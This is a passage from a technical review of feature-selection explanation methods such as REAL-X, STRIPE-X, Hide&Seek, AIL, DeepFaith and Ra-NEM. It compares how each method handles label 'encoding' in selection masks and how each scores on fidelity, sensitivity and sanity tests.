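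Puli and colleagues use the definition to test methods for scoring explanations. EVAL-X scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the true label given the selected values. The scores for the coin example are below, where higher is better and the last column shows a new measure, STRIPE-X.

| Selection | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ and the copied coin | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
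| Only the copied coin | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always x₁ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always x₃ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the explainer may select any number of features, an explanation that does not encode gets the best EVAL-X score, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general. But if the explainer may select only one feature, the encoding explanation scores best. Strictly requiring expressiveness can therefore bring encoding back, even with an evaluator that can't learn the code.

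This also affects REAL-X, because its explainer is trained against much the same measure. Puli and colleagues let it select only one feature on artificial data and found that it hid the branch feature for at least 80% of inputs. They then used four-patch images in which a colour on the left determined whether the upper or lower animal picture set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it selected the relevant animal and hid the colour in every image.

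STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(E_v; y | x_v),

where E_v records whether the explainer chose selection v. The mutual information is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. In the coin example it is about 0.10, and the table uses α = 20, the value in Puli and colleagues' experiments. They prove that for any given encoding explanation, a large enough α pushes its score below that of any explanation that does not encode. A score below minus the entropy of the label, −0.69 for two equally common labels, is then a sign of encoding.

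The proof assumes exact probabilities. In practice, other networks estimate both parts of the score. With α = 20, a small error in the estimated penalty can make an explanation without encoding look like one with it, but a small α can leave real encoding undetected.

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to explanations by the language model Llama 3. They wrote short reviews with one adjective for the day and one for the film, and ended some of them with a remark that the adjectives should be swapped. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment towards the film and for all the words its selection was based on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective that was. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. Since Llama 3 had no approximator and no length penalty, joint training can't be the only cause of encoding.

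### Selecting features without seeing the whole input

An explainer can only encode information it has access to. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) therefore requires that the probability of a selection depend only on the values of the selected features. Otherwise, a reader who knows how the explainer selects features could infer something from the selection about the label (label leakage) or the hidden features (feature leakage).

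L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth existing explainer, TabNet, were tested on an artificial problem with ten binary features. The problem is small enough to compute the best possible accuracy without leakage for any average number of selected features. All four methods exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depended on five pairs of them.

Their own method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. At each step it either stops or reveals another feature, based only on the values it has already revealed. It can't hide a feature again. On artificial data like Jethani and colleagues', SUWR always selected the branch feature and found at least 97% of the relevant features on average.

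SUWR has to choose the first feature before any of the input is revealed, so the choice can't depend on the input. If only one feature is allowed and the features can take any combination of values, an instance-wise explanation is therefore impossible. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this holds for any method without leakage. SUWR also has to run its explainer once per step, which is slow for large inputs unless each step reveals several features. Its guarantee covers only the predictions that SUWR makes from the revealed features. An existing classifier with access to the whole image may use other features, even if SUWR predicts its output correctly.

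The requirement also rules out some correct explanations. For example, a model might output 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, with an explainer that selects x₁ whenever x₁ is 1. At (0, 1) the explainer selects x₂, whose value alone guarantees the output. The selection also reveals that x₁ is 0, so Oosterhuis and colleagues would count it as feature leakage. It does not count as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition, because it adds no information about the output beyond the value of x₂. This weaker definition is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the selected values justify the prediction.

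### Random values in place of hidden ones

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) returns to joint training but changes what the approximator receives. In L2X and INVASE, the approximator can detect that a feature is missing. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25 degrees. The explainer can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones, and the approximator learns that a missing temperature means a warm day. Ellinson and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever all that matters about a feature is the range its value falls in, even without the separate sets of features that Jethani and colleagues' second lemma requires. They call such a feature a switch feature.

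Hide&Seek fills the gap with the temperature of a randomly chosen day. Its explainer, Hide, gives each feature a value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the approximator, Seek, receives

zᵢ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̂ᵢ,

where x̂ᵢ is a random draw from the values of that feature in the data. Because the mask is continuous, both networks can train with ordinary gradients. The length penalty starts near zero and grows during training, so that the networks learn to predict well before they have to save on features.

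Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version where the mask is all-or-nothing and the random values fit the features that remain visible, because the filled-in inputs would look exactly like real ones. But their derivation treats the choice of hidden features as fixed, while Hide chooses them after seeing the input. If a feature is a fair coin and Hide conceals it whenever it is 0, random filling turns half of those zeros into ones. Seek then receives a 1 three quarters of the time, whereas real inputs have a 1 only half the time.

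The working version is further from the ideal. It draws each feature separately, which can produce impossible combinations. It also counts a feature as unselected when mᵢ is 0.5 or less, even though 40% of the feature's value still reaches the approximator when mᵢ is 0.4.

These gaps hardly mattered on artificial data. Ellinson and colleagues used the same kind of benchmark as Jethani and colleagues, in which the sign of x₁₁ chooses between two formulas. The table gives the median share of inputs for which each explainer selected x₁₁, and typical times for training and explaining 10,000 inputs:

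| Explainer | Switch feature selected | Time |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | about 58% | 3 seconds |
| INVASE | about 51% | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| REAL-X | 100% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 5 seconds |

INVASE's figure is close to what the theory suggests. The two signs of x₁₁ are equally likely, so an explainer that leaves the feature out for one sign selects it half the time. When the researchers corrected only this mistake by hand, INVASE found at least 99.8% of the relevant features.

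Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, although both papers from 2024 found that it leaks. The results are compatible. REAL-X's approximator can't use a code in the mask, so training favors selecting the switch feature if the length penalty allows it. Under a tight limit, the explainer scores better by selecting the feature that the switch points to, and this selection reveals the state of the switch.

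Hide&Seek did less well on real features. Ellinson and colleagues took bills, payments and ages from the records of 30,000 credit-card customers and generated artificial labels so that they knew which features mattered. Age was the switch feature. Bills and payments are highly correlated from one month to the next. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of relevant features found with the share of selected features that are relevant.

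| How the label depends on the features | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: product of two features | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| B: sum of four squares | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| C: mixed formula with four features | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Age switches between A and B | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Age switches between A and C | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Age switches between B and C | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek was still the best of the three whenever there was a switch, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected in those cases were irrelevant, compared with 3% or 4% on independent artificial features. For the sum of squares, which has no switch, INVASE was perfect and Hide&Seek found only two thirds of the relevant features. Part of the reason may be that drawing each bill separately produces payment histories that no customer has. But correlation alone may not explain these results, because Hide&Seek had the best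 average score on artificial data even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9.

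## Adversarial Infidelity Learning: one explainer for all four properties

REAL-X and Hide&Seek counter encoding by changing what the approximator learns from. Liang and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2020, which uses the features the explainer leaves out. If the ten words selected from a film review are the ones that matter, the other words should contain little information about the model's output. Their method, Adversarial Infidelity Learning (AIL), trains a second approximator on the unselected features and penalises the explainer when this approximator predicts well.

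### Two approximators with opposite roles

The explainer E receives an input x and the model's output y for that input. It returns non-negative scores that add up to 1, and the k highest-scoring features form the selection S. One approximator, Aₛ, predicts y from the selected features x_S. The other, Aᵤ, predicts y from the unselected features x_U. The goal is

max I(x_S; y) − I(x_U; y).

L2X maximises only the first term. Liang and colleagues' first theorem turns this goal into a rule for single inputs: choose the selection with the highest expected value of log p(y | x_S) − log p(y | x_U). The two approximators estimate these probabilities, as in L2X. With Lₛ and Lᵤ as their average prediction errors, training alternates between two steps:

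1. Adjust Aₛ and Aᵤ to minimise Lₛ + Lᵤ, so that both predict y as well as they can.
2. Adjust E to minimise Lₛ − Lᵤ, so that Aₛ predicts better and Aᵤ worse.

The first step matters more here than in L2X, because a weak Aᵤ underestimates the information in the unselected features and so makes almost any selection look good. A weak approximator for the selected features instead makes the explainer look worse than it is, because it underestimates their information.

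In the second step, where Aᵤ is fixed, the explainer lowers its loss most by making Aᵤ confidently wrong rather than unsure. But with two classes, predictions that are always wrong are as informative as predictions that are always right, because they can be reversed. Aᵤ learns to reverse them in the next round, so only repeated alternation between the steps pushes the explainer towards leaving no information in the unselected features.

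During training, k noisy draws produce a soft mask v, as in L2X. Aₛ receives the input multiplied by v, and Aᵤ receives it multiplied by 1 − v. If v is 0.8 for some word, Aᵤ still gets a fifth of that word's value. After training, the user keeps the top k features.

An untrained explainer gets only indirect feedback through the approximators, so Liang and colleagues add a warm start. They combine the explainer's scores z with scores r from a fast existing method, the gradient multiplied by the input. In the m-th pass through the data, the combined scores are proportional to

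z^(m/(m+1)) · r^(1/(m+1)).

If z = (0.5, 0.5) and r = (0.8, 0.2), the result is (0.67, 0.33) in the first pass and (0.53, 0.47) in the ninth. On film reviews, the warm start sped up early training but did not improve the final scores.

### Where the four properties enter

| Property | Part of the system meant to secure it | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | The user sets k | None |
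| Fidelity | The losses of the two approximators | Agreement with the model's output |
| Low sensitivity | None | Yeh and colleagues' sensitivity score, on images and game data |
| Sanity | The explainer receives the model's output | Randomisation tests on film reviews |

As with LIME, a fixed k guarantees a short explanation but not the right length. The choice of k can also change how features are ranked. In *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that words L2X chose with k = 5 could look irrelevant when they retrained it with k = 10. AIL uses the same sampling method, so it may have the same problem.

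To satisfy sanity, an explainer would ideally take the whole model as an input. Liang and colleagues describe using the model's output instead as a compromise. The output is a weak substitute because different models can return the same output for the same input. The linear models f and g from the first example both return 6.1 at (1, 1, 1, 1), so an explainer trained for f gives the same scores at this input whether it receives f's output or g's.

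Training a new explainer for g would usually reveal the difference, because f and g disagree on other inputs. But this fails if two features are identical throughout the data. A model that uses feature A and a model that uses feature D then give the same output for every real input, so their explainers train on the same examples. Only the warm start distinguishes the two models during training, and its effect fades.

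This is because training never runs the model on an altered input. Liang and colleagues use Aₛ instead to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, which is also why Hooker and colleagues retrain their classifiers. But the explainer then learns which features predict the model's output, and the model may not use those features.

### Ten words from a film review

The main test used a convolutional network that classified IMDB film reviews with 88.60% accuracy. Each explainer selected ten words per review. Liang and colleagues checked how often a prediction from only those words, or from the rest of the review, agreed with the model's original output. They made each check with both the model itself and a newly trained approximator. Twenty Tencent employees also guessed the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten words alone.

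The table gives agreement in per cent. High values are better for the selected words and for people, and low values are better after the selected words are removed. VIBI is a variant of L2X that pushes explanations to be brief, and CXPlain is a trained explainer that also uses the true labels.

| Explainer | Model, selected words | Model, words removed | New approximator, selected words | New approximator, words removed | People |
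|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.75 | 82.13 | 88.53 | 82.96 | 83.98 |
| SHAP | 50.17 | 99.16 | 50.24 | 99.50 | 53.22 |
| CXPlain | 90.60 | 80.01 | 90.70 | 83.04 | 84.97 |
| L2X | 89.23 | 82.90 | 89.05 | 83.81 | 83.49 |
| VIBI | 90.79 | 80.36 | 90.12 | 82.57 | 84.33 |
| AIL | 98.48 | 59.05 | 98.70 | 81.83 | 92.98 |

AIL is clearly ahead, but some of the baselines look too weak. SHAP does no better than chance, which suggests poor settings rather than a useless method. Vo and colleagues later ran three of the same baselines on IMDB with a different classifier and measured 84.80% for L2X, 79.00% for LIME and 56.80% for VIBI on the first of these checks. So a baseline's score can depend heavily on the classifier and the implementation.

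### What each part contributes

Liang and colleagues also removed the three parts of their system one at a time:

| Version | Model, selected words | Model, words removed | New approximator, selected words | New approximator, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.48 | 59.05 | 98.70 | 81.83 |
| Explainer without the model's output | 92.47 | 54.28 | 91.99 | 79.82 |
| No adversarial part | 78.31 | 97.62 | 99.33 | 94.42 |
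| No warm start | 98.38 | 60.22 | 98.97 | 81.07 |

The results in the third row look like encoding. Without the adversarial part, a new approximator recovers the model's output from the selected words in 99.33% of reviews, while the model itself does so in only 78.31%. Of the two, only the new approximator could have learned a code. Unusual inputs could also explain the model's low figure, but the full system's inputs are just as unusual, and there the two figures differ by only 0.2 points.

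L2X also has no adversarial part, yet it shows almost no gap (89.23% against 89.05%). L2X has to infer the label from the review, whereas this explainer receives the label and can easily encode it. The input meant to secure sanity may therefore have created much of the encoding that the adversarial part then had to remove. However, L2X also lacks the warm start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that input.

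Without this extra input (second row), the model's agreement on the selected words falls to 92.47%, which reduces AIL's lead over VIBI to less than two points. The explainer also does slightly better on both removal checks. The output thus helps the explainer find words that are enough for the label, and the adversarial part helps it find words whose removal matters.

### How much the extra input explains

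An explainer that receives the label can score well on the first check by picking any words that support that label. Suppose a model adds up word weights, and a review contains "excellent" (+3), "charming" (+2), "slow" (−1) and "flat" (−2). The total is +2, so the model classifies the review as positive. With k = 2, an explainer given the label "positive" picks "excellent" and "charming", and the model outputs "positive" for those two words. If the explainer is given the label "negative" instead, it can pick "slow" and "flat", and the model outputs "negative".

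Vo and colleagues found that this is possible for nearly all real reviews. Their explainer, AIM, learns a separate list of word weights for each class. For each review, they selected ten words to support each class. The classifier predicted negative from the words selected for that class in 98.09% of cases, and positive from the other set in 98.96%. Both selections must therefore have worked for at least 97% of the reviews, whatever the classifier predicted from the full text. The two sets had almost no words in common. LIME's selections succeeded only about 50% of the time for each class, so the result requires an explainer trained for the purpose. AIM's own figures fell to between 55% and 85% on a news dataset with four topics.

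AIL's 98.48% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and so is its good result with people, who can also infer a label from words chosen to support it. The removal check is harder to pass this way. In the example, removing "excellent" and "charming" turns the total negative, but removing "slow" and "flat" leaves it positive. The best evidence that AIL improved fidelity is that removing its ten words changed the model's label in 41% of reviews, compared with 20% for VIBI and CXPlain.

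### Images and game data

Liang and colleagues ran four more two-class tests. Three separated handwritten 3s from 8s, pullovers from another garment (the paper calls it a coat in one place and a shirt in another), and gorillas from zebras. The fourth used sensor data from a mobile game by Tencent, their employer, to tell teenage players from adults. The table gives AIL's agreement with the model as a percentage.

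| Data and selection | Model, selected features | Model, features removed | New approximator, selected features | New approximator, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 25 of 784 pixels | 99.04 | 74.70 | 99.80 | 99.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 64 of 784 pixels | 97.80 | 66.65 | 99.80 | 99.65 |
| ImageNet, 10% of pixels | 83 | 98 | 90 | 93 |
| Game data, 10% of features | 95.68 | 82.24 | 95.33 | 82.37 |

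AIL does worse on digits than on reviews. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 99.45% on the first check and 67.64% on the second, both better than AIL. Fifteen machine-learning experts also classified the digits from the selected pixels. Liang and colleagues write that AIL significantly outperformed the baselines in this test, but they report 94.46% for AIL, 94.58% for gradient times input and 94.57% for CXPlain.

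On ImageNet, AIL has the highest agreement on the selected pixels, five points above L2X and VIBI. But removing the pixels it selects changes the model's prediction for only 2% of images, compared with 9% for the plain gradient. Liang and colleagues report no baselines for the game data, so it's unclear whether 95.68% is good.

The last column shows that the adversarial part largely fails on small images. A new approximator still predicts the output from the unselected digit pixels 99.70% of the time. If the two classes are equally common, this accuracy means that the unselected pixels and the shape of the gap contain at least 0.97 of the label's one bit of information. That isn't surprising, since 759 pixels remain after the explainer removes 25. The result is also consistent with the weight Liang and colleagues gave the adversarial loss, which was only 0.001 on MNIST and 1 on the other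 datasets.

### Low sensitivity without a term for it

No part of the training rewards low sensitivity, but AIL had the lowest score on all three image datasets:

| Explainer | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 139 | 2,528 | about 1,000,000 |
| LIME | 62.6 | 61.03 | 76.1 |
| CXPlain | 91.8 | 107 | 41.38 |
| L2X | 6.90 | 1.76 | 41.32 |
| VIBI | 6.35 | 17.36 | 40.10 |
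| AIL | 6.11 | 0.70 | 39.91 |

L2X does almost as well as AIL on digits and ImageNet, so something the two share must account for most of AIL's large differences from the gradient. Scale may also play a part. AIL's scores add up to 1, so two lists of them can differ by at most 1.41, or 141%, while the gradient has no such limit.

AIL's score of 0.70 on Fashion-MNIST may have a less flattering cause. Liang and colleagues observe that its masks focus on "relatively fixed local regions", while VIBI's follow the contours of each garment. A mask that is nearly the same for every image has low sensitivity for the same reason that a constant explanation does.

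The masks can be similar and still be correct. The garments are all centred and upright, so the classifier may rely on the same area each time, for example the middle of the chest to detect a row of buttons. One could test this by averaging the masks and applying the same 64 pixels to every image. If the agreement stayed near 97.80%, the method would have found one good pixel ranking for the whole dataset, and choosing pixels separately for each image would add almost nothing.

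### One shared word in ten

To test sanity, Liang and colleagues randomised the model and, separately, its training labels, then measured the cosine between the resulting selection masks and the original ones. For two masks of ten words each, the cosine is the number of shared words divided by ten. The scores were 9.39% and 10.25%, so the selections shared about one word on average.

Two random selections of ten words from a review of n words share 100/n words on average. For a 200-word review, that is half a word, or a cosine of 5%. Chance would give 9.39% for a review of about 107 words. Most IMDB reviews are longer, so the 9.39% overlap is probably somewhat above chance, but it is still low enough to pass the test.

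Liang and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times, but they do not report the overlap between two explainers trained on the same unchanged model, a control that L2X also needs. The test also can't rule out encoding, as the one-pixel code showed.

### When a faithful mask reveals the class

Liang and colleagues' second theorem, that AIL "encourages" the mask v to be independent of the output y, is their main argument against encoding, which they call the combinatorial shortcuts problem. If the mask contains no information about the output, Aₛ can't predict the output from the mask alone and has to use the values of the selected features.

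The proof assumes that Aᵤ receives the mask along with the unselected features. Information theory then gives

I(v; y) ≤ I((x_U, v); y),

because adding the unselected features can't reduce the information in the mask. If training drives the right-hand side to zero, the mask is independent of the output. In practice it stays well above zero. On MNIST it is at least 0.97 bits out of 1, so the inequality allows the mask to reveal almost everything. On IMDB, where the new approximator predicts the output from the remaining words in 81.83% of reviews, it is at least 0.32 bits.

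The adversarial part may not even discourage a code on MNIST. Suppose the explainer marks a 3 by keeping one particular pixel and an 8 by keeping another. Aᵤ might detect this code from which pixel is missing, but it can already classify the digit from the other pixels. The code therefore hardly changes Aᵤ's error, so the explainer receives almost no penalty for using it.

A more basic problem is that independence is not always desirable. Suppose the model f(x) = 2x₁ − 2x₂ has only two possible inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), for which it outputs 2 and −2. With k = 1, a faithful explanation selects x₁ for the first input and x₂ for the second, so the mask alone determines the output.

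To make the mask independent of the output, the explainer could always select x₁. At (0, 1), keeping only x₁ gives an output of 0 instead of −2, and removing x₁ changes nothing. The explanation fails both sufficiency and comprehensiveness for half the inputs. Aₛ would not detect the failure, because it can learn that x₁ = 0 means a negative output. Every mask independent of the output is wrong at least half the time here, so no explainer can have both independence and fidelity.

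AIL's actual training would probably choose the faithful mask in this example. The explainer hides features by setting them to zero, so after a faithful selection Aᵤ receives (0, 0) in both cases and can only guess. If x₁ is always selected, Aᵤ receives x₂ and predicts perfectly. The training loss therefore favours a mask that depends completely on the output, the opposite of the theorem's conclusion. The theorem does not apply because Aᵤ receives the same value for a hidden feature as for one that was already zero.

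How often the conflict arises depends on the data. In reviews, "great" and "awful" can appear anywhere, so the positions of the selected words need not reveal the label. To separate a 3 from an 8, a classifier may check whether the same pixels on the left are dark, so the positions of those pixels need not reveal the digit either. The conflict is more likely in tables, where each column has a fixed meaning and different columns may lead to approval and refusal. Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding avoids the conflict by letting the mask depend on the output as long as the mask adds nothing to what the selected values already reveal. In the example, x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 1 determines the output, so the faithful mask does not count as encoding.

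### DeepFaith: training on ten measures

AIL trains for fidelity through substitute networks, while some later explainers train directly on the measures used to evaluate explanations. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains on ten measures of fidelity. Four of them measure the correlation between the summed scores of the removed features and the change in output. The other six, including insertion and deletion, use only the ranking of the features.

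Training has two stages. In the first, up to 14 existing methods explain each input. Guo and colleagues discard near-duplicates and any explanation that falls in roughly the worst 13% to 22% on at least one of the ten measures, and a transformer network learns to imitate the remaining explanations. In the second stage, the emphasis shifts gradually to another loss, which rewards a high correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes in output.

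Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible correlation for every collection of feature subsets would also be best on all ten measures. They call this a theoretical ground truth. But the proof assumes that such an explanation exists, and for many models it doesn't. Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model is a counterexample. Removing each feature alone lowers its output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the scores would have to fall from x₁ to x₄, and the first two features would have a higher total than the last two. But removing the first two together lowers the output by only 14, while removing the last two together lowers it by 19, so no list of scores can match both orders.

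DeepFaith had the best or joint-best average rank across the ten measures on 12 combinations of data and model. Its average rank ranged from 1.8 to 4.4, so other methods often beat it on individual measures. For film reviews and one type of network, its correlation on a version of infidelity, where higher is better, was 0.038, compared with 0.324 for Integrated Gradients. The low score is surprising because the second loss rewards almost the same quantity.

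LIME and SHAP were weak baselines because they used only ten altered copies of each input, even though the images had 196 patches and the reviews had up to 500 words. LIME normally uses thousands of copies. The detailed results for two different image tasks are also identical to the last digit, which must be a mistake.

DeepFaith was ranked on inputs that it did not train on, so the network did learn something general. But all ten measures had already helped to choose its training examples, and none of them concerns sensitivity or sanity. Once trained, DeepFaith explains an input without access to the model. If someone updates the model, DeepFaith's scores stay the same until the explainer is retrained, whereas AIL at least receives the updated model's output.

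### Ra-NEM: training on insertion and deletion curves

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train an image explainer on the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, takes four steps for each training image:

1. The explainer scores every pixel.
2. It adds random noise to the scores and keeps the top k pixels, where k is also random.
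3. It replaces the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
4. The original classifier processes the result, and the explainer changes so as to raise the probability of the original class.

The insertion score is this probability averaged over all values of k. Each pass uses only six values of k per image. Under Møller and colleagues' error bound, about 185 values would be needed to guarantee an estimate within 0.1 of the true area with 95% confidence, but much of the noise averages out over thousands of images.

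Unlike AIL, Ra-NEM has no approximator that could learn a code, because the classifier stays fixed. Møller and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four classifiers. The main fidelity score in the table is insertion minus deletion. The table includes RISE, the random-masking method, and IBA, which adds noise to limit how much information each region can pass on. IBA has figures for only three of the classifiers.

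| Method | Insertion minus deletion (high is better) | Sensitivity (low is better) | Correlation after randomisation (near 0 is better) | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.374 | 1.298 | 0.016 | 0.092 |
| RISE | 0.422 | 0.362 | −0.017 | 12.835 |
| IBA | 0.455 | 0.189 | −0.222 | 0.240 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.152 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

Ra-NEM did best on three of the four classifiers. On the fourth, VGG16, it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, even though it was trained on the measure and RISE was not. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts its scores in one pass, while most of the other methods probe the classifier again for each image.

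The comparison of Ra-NEM's score of 0.607 on ResNet-50 with the scores of three gradient methods also needs care, because the gradient scores listed are identical to those methods' averages over all four classifiers.

### Gains on measures outside the training

Sensitivity is Ra-NEM's most convincing gain, because the training loss has no term for it. A constant map would have even lower sensitivity, but it couldn't reach the highest insertion and deletion scores on photographs whose objects appear in different places.

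The randomisation result, which Møller and colleagues call "not surprising", is less informative. Ra-NEM's explainer takes the classifier's internal activity as input rather than the image. Randomising the classifier changes this activity, so the map would change whether or not it had been correct.

They also report the share of the image that one must remove, starting with the highest-scoring pixels, before the predicted class changes. For ResNet-50 this share is 17% with Ra-NEM and 24% with RISE. Ra-NEM did not train on this exact measure, but the measure adds little independent evidence because it is closely related to the deletion curve and also replaces the removed pixels with zeros.

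The choice of filling also matters in the main test. For one classifier, ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM leads RISE by 0.199 when zeros replace the removed pixels, but by only 0.063 when a blurred copy replaces them. A third comparison used random noise. The methods ranked in the same order each time, but Ra-NEM had been trained with all three fillings.

### A score that was the training target

Møller and colleagues defend the curves as a training target because the field widely accepts them as measures of fidelity. Training on them is reasonable if they measure exactly what the user wants to know. Someone who needs the smallest set of pixels that preserves a classifier's answer against a blurred background should search for that set directly. A high insertion score on new images is then good evidence that the explainer finds such sets, and training on the measure doesn't weaken that evidence.

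The score is weaker evidence for a broader claim, such as that the classifier uses the highlighted pixels on ordinary photographs, because training can raise the score without making the claim true. Suppose x₃ equals 1 in all real data, and a model outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₃ = 1 and 0 when x₃ = 0. At (1, 1, 1) the output is 2. Setting x₁ to zero lowers it to 1, but setting x₃ to zero lowers it to 0.

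An explainer trained on this deletion curve learns to put x₃ first. That ranking gets the best possible score, even though x₃ explains none of the differences between real inputs. A method that did not train on the curve might also rank x₃ first, but only by accident. Replacing removed features with values from real data would expose the problem, because x₃ would stay at 1 and removing it would change nothing.

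A good score on a different kind of test is therefore stronger evidence than a better score on the training target. Shanklin and colleagues add that even a perfectly reliable metric may measure the wrong requirement. For DeepFaith and Ra-NEM, useful tests would include new ways of filling the gaps, and models whose important features the researchers know in advance, as in LIME's test with at most ten words.
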